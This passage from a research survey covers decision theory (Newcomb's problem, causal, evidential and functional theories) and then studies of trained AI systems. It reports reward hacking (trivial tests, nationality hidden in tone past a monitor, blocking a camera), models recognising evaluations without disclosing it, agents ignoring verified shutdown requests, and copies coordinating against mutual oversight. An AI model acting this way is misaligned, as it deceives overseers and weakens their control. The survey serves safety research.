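\text{both boxes:}\quad & 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000.
\end{aligned}$$

### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

Causal decision theory places the intervention on the act. As Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, its founders mostly described this with counterfactuals. For Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the value of an act A is

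$$U(A) = \sum_O P(A \mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} O)\,V(O),$$

where V(O) is the value of outcome O, and the boxed arrow means "if the agent did A, O would happen". David Lewis averaged over hypotheses about how outcomes depend on the agent's choice, and Brian Skyrms over the factors outside its influence. The agent can't influence what is already in the opaque box, so in every version it takes both.

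Evidential decision theory conditions on the act instead. Taking one box is good evidence that the box is full, so the expected values are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. But conditioning leads to odd recommendations when a correlation has nothing to do with prediction. In one example, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 percent of them cancer, while only 1 percent of other people get cancer. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smoked and no one else did, conditioning would give $11,000 for smoking and $990,000 for abstaining, even though abstaining can't remove the lesion. Some versions of evidential decision theory recommend smoking, but they also recommend taking both boxes.

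*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory that recommends smoking and taking one box. An agent following the theory treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output with the best consequences. The predictor's model of the agent computes roughly the same function, much as two calculators can compute the same sum. The lesion does not compute this function, so the agent's risk of cancer stays the same whichever output it imagines.

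Causal decision theorists know that people who take both boxes usually leave with $1,000. Their standard defense is that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, and that any agent can take just one.

### Choosing a policy before looking

Choosing an act and choosing a policy give different results in the transparent version of the problem, where the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when it sees the million. An agent that has already seen the million gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, whether it intervenes on its act or conditions on it. But the predictor foresees this, so such an agent rarely sees the million and averages $11,000. An agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 when it sees the million, and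 take it otherwise, averages $990,010.

To choose this policy, the agent must evaluate complete rules for responding to what it might see, without conditioning on what it actually sees. Decision theorists call this updatelessness. A causal agent that learned of the problem before the prediction would pay up to $979,000 to bind itself to such a policy, because the commitment would affect what the predictor does. After the prediction, it would see no reason to commit.

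Here the predictor must predict the agent's policy, because predicting only the act can lead to a contradiction. If the predictor tried to fill the box exactly when the agent would take one box, an agent could take both boxes when it saw the million and one box when it didn't, making every prediction wrong.

### Drawing the theories on one graph

A mechanised causal graph adds a node for each variable's mechanism, which is the rule or probabilities that determine the variable's value given its parents. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use these graphs to represent decision theories as operations on different nodes. In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule affects the payoff along two paths, one through the act and one through the prediction.

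An intervention on the act cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the act, so the act is not evidence about the prediction. Conditioning on the act leaves that arrow in place, so the act is evidence about the rule and therefore about the prediction. An intervention on the decision rule changes both the act and the prediction.

Functional decision theory also intervenes on the decision rule, but its graph has arrows for logical dependence as well as physical causes. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Changing the rule in one copy has no physical effect on the other, so a causal agent defects even when it chooses a policy rather than an act. A functional agent imagines the program itself giving a different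 output, which changes what both copies do, so it cooperates.

| Theory | Operation | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Game against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Condition on the act | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Causal | Intervene on the act | Both | Both | Defect |
| Policy-level evidential | Condition on the decision rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Policy-level causal | Intervene on the decision rule, physical arrows only | One box | One box | Defect |
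| Functional | Intervene on the decision rule, logical arrows included | One box | One box | Cooperate |

### Before or after the policy

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) uses mechanised graphs to distinguish interventions by their timing. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism before agents choose their decision rules, so they can adapt. A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable after they have chosen. Mr Jones faced a pre-policy intervention when somebody told him in advance that they would change his lawn.

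Suppose somebody replaces the million with $500. A policy-level agent that learns of the swap before settling on its policy takes both boxes, which averages $1,005, compared with $495 for taking one. If the swap happens secretly after the agent has settled on its policy, the agent takes one box and averages $495. According to *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024), the graph needs an arrow from a mechanism to a decision rule exactly when the best rule depends on that mechanism. Here the best rule depends on the payoffs, so the graph needs an arrow from the payoffs to the decision rule.

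The same division applies to an agent's own deliberation. When the agent imagines a different act, the predictor's response stays fixed because she has already responded to its decision rule, but when it imagines a different rule, her response changes too. Researchers could in principle measure both effects. If they randomly assigned acts in a way the predictor couldn't foresee, people who took both boxes would earn $1,000 more on average. If they randomly assigned decision rules before she made her predictions, people who took one box would earn $979,000 more on average.

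An agent that intervenes only on its act might still take one box if it is unsure whether it is real. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) explores the idea that the agent should think it might exist only in the predictor's mind. Suppose it gives this a probability of 1 percent and cares about what the real agent wins. If the predictor uses the imagined agent's choice as her prediction, taking one box has a 1 percent chance of causing her to put in the million. That chance is worth $10,000, while the expected loss from leaving the other box is only $990.

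### What each placement can lose

Intervening on the act can lead to bad bets, much as imposing the state of a shutdown button did. Suppose an agent in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow and has perfectly predicted whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth $1,000,000 and the journey costs $1,000. Since Death will be wherever she goes, she should stay and save the fare. But if she intervenes on her act, she treats Death's location as fixed, so whichever city she leans towards, the other looks safer.

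Suppose she ends up about equally likely to choose either city. She then calculates that she has about a 50 percent chance of surviving in either one. For $1, somebody offers her a random coin that even Death can't predict. Using the coin really would give her a 50 percent chance of survival, but she turns it down because it seems no better than choosing for herself.

An agent that chooses by policy may knowingly take the larger loss in the case it faces. Suppose a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a loss of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless the agent pays $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she wrongly expects a refuser to pay in 9 of 10,000 cases, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average and a policy of paying loses $1,000. A functional agent therefore refuses, even after the demand has arrived and refusing is certain to lose it $1,000,000.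 It would pay only if she made this mistake in more than 1 of 1,000 cases.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether we judge the agent by how it does in its actual situation or by how it does on average across all the situations it might have faced. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes comparing decision theories by imagining an intervention, such as education, that makes a whole population follow each one. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is Sjölander's own, in which agents maximize a subjective model of their counterfactual utility.

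### Where to put the miracle

Interventions on acts raise a further puzzle if the laws of nature are deterministic, because the laws and the state of the world in 1900 then determine everything anyone does today. An agent that imagines acting differently must suppose either that a law failed or that the past was different.

Lewis imagined a small "miracle" that breaks the laws of nature shortly before the act, with almost all of earlier history unchanged. The do-operator is similar because it replaces the mechanism that would have produced the act. Other philosophers keep the laws and let the past differ all the way back to the beginning of the universe. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, adapts two bets from Arif Ahmed to show that both approaches lead to problems.

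Suppose the agent is certain that no miracle ever happens.

| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

Bet A is plainly better, but an agent that imagines a miracle whenever it imagines choosing differently will take B. If it expects to take A, it thinks it will win $10 and would have won $11 with B. If it expects to take B, it thinks it will win $1 and would have won nothing with A. B looks $1 better either way, so the agent wins $1 instead of $10. An agent that imagines a different past instead makes the right choice here, but loses a bet with the same payoffs on how the universe began.

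Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* gives Suzie a choice between two bets on the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is $9 better in both cases, so Ahmed expects causal decision theorists to recommend it. But if determinism is true, taking Bet 1 always loses $1 and taking Bet 2 always wins $1.

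Wolfgang Schwarz doesn't share Ahmed's judgment about this case and thinks the wording is misleading. If the past "causes" an act, the act must happen, so it isn't clear that the proposition is beyond the agent's control.

### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, avoids that objection by using a proposition H that is only about the state of the world at the start of 1900. Let L be a set of deterministic laws that the agent thinks are more likely than not to be true. H is true if the world was then in a state that, under L, leads the agent to raise its hand today, and false otherwise.

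In the first case, the agent wins 1 point for raising its hand if L is true, or for keeping it down if L is false. It should surely raise its hand. In the second case, it gets a large prize M if H is true, and a small prize T for keeping its hand down. This is Newcomb's problem again, and a causal decision theorist should keep the hand down, since H is about the year 1900, which nobody can now affect.

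Write P_up and P_down for the agent's probabilities when it supposes that its hand goes up or stays down. If L is true and the hand goes up, H must be true. If H is true and the hand stays down, L must be false. Raising the hand in the first case requires P_up(L) to exceed P_down(not L), so

$$P_{\text{up}}(H) \ge P_{\text{up}}(L) > P_{\text{down}}(\text{not } L) \ge P_{\text{down}}(H).$$

The agent must therefore treat H as more likely if it raises its hand. If M is large enough to outweigh T, the agent then raises its hand in the second case too.

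The proof applies to any theory that values options by averaging over supposed probabilities, as long as it uses the same method of supposing in both cases. Moving the miracle can't solve the problem for such a theory. Evidential decision theorists can accept the result because they already favor taking one box. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) exclude combinations of acts and circumstances that would violate the laws. Elga, a causal decision theorist, finds each of the conflicting assumptions appealing and doesn't choose which to give up.

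### Two ways to answer the bets

Gallow wants to hold both the laws and the past fixed. For the bet on miracles, he uses a causal model whose variables are the agent's choice, whether a miracle happens, and the winnings. The choice doesn't influence whether a miracle happens, so an intervention on the choice leaves "no miracle" in place, and the agent takes Bet A. A separate model replaces the miracle with the beginning of the universe and gives the right answer for the other bet.

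But no single model can contain the choice, the miracle and the beginning of the universe, because Gallow requires that a model's variables can take any combination of values, and the same beginning without a miracle would force the same choice. He therefore accepts that if the agent had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle. He also accepts that the universe would even then have begun as it did. To avoid a contradiction, he gives up the principle that whatever follows from these two claims together would also have been true. His theory doesn't settle whether a different choice would have required either a miracle or a different past.

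In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) questions whether the agent in Elga's two cases would have the same probabilities by the time it acts. While an agent deliberates, the prizes on offer change how likely it thinks it is to choose each option. That changes what it thinks a predictor foresaw, and the laws of nature are a kind of predictor.

Suppose an agent in Hoboken thinks it is 75 percent likely to stay there and 25 percent likely to take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected it to leave. Staying has an expected value of $7.50, and leaving $3.75. The agent therefore leans further towards staying, which makes it more confident that the $10 is in Hoboken, and this repeats until it is sure it will stay.

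In another problem, the agent gets $20 if the predictor expected it to stay, and an extra $5 if it leaves for Secaucus. Leaving is $5 better whatever the predictor expected, so the same agent becomes sure it will leave. The agent starts both problems with the same beliefs but ends with different ones. Fusco argues that a causal agent can likewise raise its hand in Elga's first case and keep it down in the second.

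One could object that the agent might face both problems at once, but Fusco replies that the prizes then add up. In New Jersey, staying would pay $30 if the predictors expected it and nothing otherwise, while leaving would pay $25 or $20. Neither choice is better in both cases, so causal decision theorists aren't committed to either.

Fusco's answer makes the agent's choice depend on where its deliberation starts. Under the standard rules, which Skyrms developed, the agent stays in Hoboken for $10 although going to Secaucus would almost certainly have brought it $15. Fusco prefers a more permissive version that would also allow the agent to go to Secaucus.

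### If an algorithm had given another answer

If an agent using functional decision theory has a decision function that returns "one box" for a certain input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336. To evaluate taking both boxes, the agent must work out what would follow if a mathematical fact were false, and there is no agreed account of how to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of functional decision theory compared with causal decision theory.

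Their formula requires a graph of everything that depends on the function's output, and they don't know how to construct one from observation and experiment. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how a functional agent could learn what it needs to know.

The gap matters most when the predictor doesn't run an exact copy of the agent's program. If she runs one, her prediction clearly depends on the program's output. If she guesses from the agent's age and home town, her prediction is more like the lesion, however accurate it is. A rough psychological model falls somewhere in between. Without a way to decide how much her prediction would change with the program's output, the agent can't tell whether taking one box gains $979,000, loses $1,000 or has a result somewhere in between.

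The agent can't avoid this problem by asking what would happen if it used a different function. The predictor modelled the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would still have to imagine her predicting as though that function had behaved differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians already reason about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be false. The analogy fits an agent that doesn't yet know what it will decide, but it gives the agent no procedure to follow. They also point out that the agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor would respond, and that people often manage this in practice.

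The strongest reply from defenders of intervening on the decision procedure is that causal agents also compare situations that can't happen, since a deterministic machine can perform only one act. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* even adds impossible worlds to the causal theory to repair its handling of bets on the laws of nature. Yudkowsky and Soares treat imagined situations as tools for choosing, which the agent doesn't have to believe are possible. This view answers the complaint that nobody can control a mathematical fact, but it doesn't tell the agent which facts to change in the imagined situation. Experiments can show what follows from assigning an act or a policy, but nobody has described an experiment that does this for the output of a function.

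MacDermott and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by conditioning on the decision rule. This requires only records of how agents with different rules fare, and it gives the same answers as functional decision theory in all three problems in the table. They think it is probably an adequate substitute, because the two seem to differ only in cases like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers think are badly defined. Agents using either method would also cooperate with their own copies. This could undermine safety schemes that rely on AI systems to police one another, and oracles might coordinate their release this way without exchanging a message.

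## Do trained systems optimize the counterfactual objective they are given?

Developers can't directly install a decision theory or an objective in a neural network. They adjust the network until it scores well in training, and many objectives can produce the same scores. The proofs about oracles, buttons and blocked paths assume an agent that maximizes the altered objective, so they apply to a trained system only if training produces such an agent.

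### Answers that never earn a score

A counterfactual oracle learns only from episodes in which nobody reads its answer. For the company whose profit is 6 without a forecast, one policy always answers 6. Another answers 6 when the random device will erase the answer and 100 when people will read it. Both policies get perfect scores because the answer of 100 never occurs in a scored episode.

The second policy needs some way to tell the episodes apart. If the device makes its random choice after the oracle has answered, the question contains no clue. But suppose most erasures happen in an automated overnight batch, while customers type their questions during the day. If c is a clue in the question, the oracle's expected reward is

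$$P(E \mid c)\;\mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E, c].$$

As long as P(E | c) is above zero, an ideal reward maximizer still gives the honest answer. If that probability is zero, every answer earns zero reward, so an oracle that can tell its answer will be read faces no penalty whatever it says.

Real training can fail even when the probability isn't quite zero. If a clue appears in 1 of 10,000 erased episodes, there is a 90 percent chance that none of 1,000 scored answers will include it. What the oracle does when it sees the clue then depends on how the network generalizes to cases without feedback. The company experiment didn't test this, because the network had no such clue.

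IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Recognizing a test is easier than predicting a random draw, though, and developers can remove most clues by handling both kinds of question the same way.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes other policies that fit the training data equally well. It mainly considers an oracle trained on historical records, which its predictions never affected. The oracle might learn to maximize its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever receive, and then give answers that lead people to ask it many easy questions. If it learned to minimize its total error instead, it might discourage people from asking anything. It might also try to make its earlier predictions come true. The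 oracle can't do any of this while training on historical records, so training can't penalize it.

Even an oracle that considers one question at a time could have learned either to report its honest estimate or to maximize its expected score. Suppose announcing a forecast of either 80 or 30 percent would make that forecast accurate. Under the quadratic rule, the first scores 0.68 on average and the second 0.58, so a score maximizer announces 80 percent, while an honest reporter has no preference between them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives a reason to expect honesty: both policies have to estimate the probabilities, but maximizing the score takes an extra calculation that doesn't improve the score in training. The paper also describes it as plausible that oracles will treat each question separately by default, but reports no known way to guarantee this or test for it.

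### Selection that restores the incentive

Developers often train several systems and keep the best. Suppose two oracles both answer 6 in erased episodes, but when people will read the answer, one says 6 and the other says 10.5. The company's profit is 7.8 if the forecast is 6 and 10.5 if the forecast is 10.5. A developer who keeps the oracle with the more accurate published forecasts will choose the self-confirming one, although both oracles earned rewards only from erased answers.

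*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates this kind of effect in two small tests. In the first, a learner predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number reduces this to about 1.25.

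The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains 0.5 now but loses 1 at the next step. The designers want an agent that ignores the future, so it should always defect, even though constant defection earns −0.5 per round and constant cooperation earns 0. Cooperation counts as a failure because it shows that the agent is giving up reward now to improve its later situation.

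Learners given ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, learners often failed the tests, although the rewards hadn't changed.

One cause is that selection can evaluate learners over a longer period than the learners optimize over. But failures occurred even when selection followed every step. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward is higher and it gets copied.

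A Q-learner with no selection step made a similar mistake. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Because it tended to repeat its moves, it often received the rewards for defecting after defecting (−0.5) and cooperating after cooperating (0). This kept its value estimates for the two moves close together, when the estimate for defection should have been clearly higher.

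Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that each learner's cooperation benefits a different learner. This reduced failures nearly to the level of ordinary training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. In a simulated news recommender, selection improved accuracy sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in learners with more than 60 percent accuracy, so a test on weaker learners would have missed it. Context swapping didn't work well in this simulation.

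The 2022 recommender experiments on path-specific objectives also used population-based training, but they applied the intervention in the selection step, which slowed the drift in users' preferences. The same precaution should apply when developers choose which finished model to release, since that choice is also a selection step.

### Learning about acts instead of policies

A learner can also end up using a different counterfactual from the one its designers had in mind. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), study learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not its next act. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. A full opaque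 box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5, so the expected rewards are

$$\text{one box: } 10p, \qquad \text{both boxes: } 10p + 5.$$

Whatever p is, the learner finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. It therefore takes both increasingly often, which lowers p and reduces the reward from both options. Its average reward is 5 + 5p, which falls towards 5, whereas always taking one box would earn 10.

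Bell and colleagues prove that such learners can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which is one where each act the agent takes is best given that it follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. The learner in effect intervenes on its act while holding fixed the predictor's response to its policy, although nobody programmed it to use causal decision theory.

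The same thing could happen on the road. If a self-driving car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, careful days might look better because they had fewer accidents. But once other drivers know that these cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them. Comparing individual days doesn't reveal this loss, because the other drivers respond to the policy.

The result in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor predicts. Bell and colleagues note that if she forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary learning problem, and a standard learner can discover that taking one box pays more. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard learners chose the option with the highest expected utility in its versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

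Whether a trained system optimizes the counterfactual objective it is given also depends on whether training gives credit to individual acts or to whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners assign values directly to policies and settle on the one that does best on average. Population-based training also compares whole policies, which helps explain why it favored cooperation in the game against a past self. A developer who wants an agent to ignore how people respond to its policy could therefore defeat that aim by adding a step that selects among whole policies.

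Some learners never settle on a policy. When Death predicts whether an agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value except in increasingly rare experiments can't do this, so it keeps switching between the cities. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss subtracts 10 and a win adds 1, simulated learners cycled through the three options, and the cycles kept getting longer. The theorems cover learners that estimate the values of actions, and Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to later work.

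### Keeping later rewards out of earlier steps

The best evidence that training can remove an incentive comes from myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). MONA rewards each action for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. Training doesn't pass rewards from later steps back to earlier ones. In the causal influence diagram, no path runs from the action through later states to its own reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over those states. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

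"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It scored lower on the training reward but higher on tests that the agents never saw.

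In the second environment, the model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the "right" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70 percent of the time. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

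The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored more by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality rarely flagged this. To confirm the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. This sharply reduced the ordinary agent's reward but barely changed the MONA agent's.

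The third environment is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent. MONA also corrected an agent that always cheated at the start, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

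### What MONA gives up

Under MONA, the overseer must judge an action by whether it looks useful, without seeing what it leads to. In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the result as the approval score. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. Basing approval on outcomes had again rewarded the agent for influencing a later decision, which MONA was meant to prevent.

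This restriction limits what the agent can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a mistake and later called brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval score is the value an expert could still obtain after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But they expected a MONA agent to earn less than an ordinary one, and they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose failures were easier to detect and less dangerous.

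MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming agent could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. MONA doesn't entirely rule out multi-step schemes either, since an action that looks good for other reasons may happen to set one up.

Heath tested whether a trained model could replace the perfect overseer in the grid. With the best learned overseer, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. This result may be weak evidence about MONA itself, because the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that seldom finishes the task also has few chances to cheat.

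The three environments show that cutting a path during training can change what a system learns. But MONA scores every step, so these experiments don't test whether good behavior carries over to episodes that are never scored. The selection problem also remains, because a developer who compared the two loan agents by their training reward would keep the one that discriminated.

### What shutdown tests measure

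*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and had seven models continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 percent on the second set. Some models confirmed the signature and carried on anyway, often to finish the task.

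Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on that set rose to 47.5 percent and Fable 5's from 0 to 23 percent. Some of this may be reasonable suspicion. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Qwen obeyed none. A shutdown test therefore has to distinguish reluctance to stop from doubt about who is asking.

These were off-the-shelf models, so the results don't show whether training on a counterfactual objective works. The test also begins when the request arrives, so an agent that had spent the previous hour persuading people not to send one could still get a perfect score by obeying it. Disobedience would count against causal indifference, which is supposed to make an agent obey, but not against neutrality about the length of its life, which gives it no reason to obey.

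A more direct test would offer an agent ways to make a request more or less likely and vary how much the agent must give up to use them. The language-model experiments on neutral agents included such a test. Hudson gave language models the transformed goal only as a prompt, so it is still unknown whether training would instill it.
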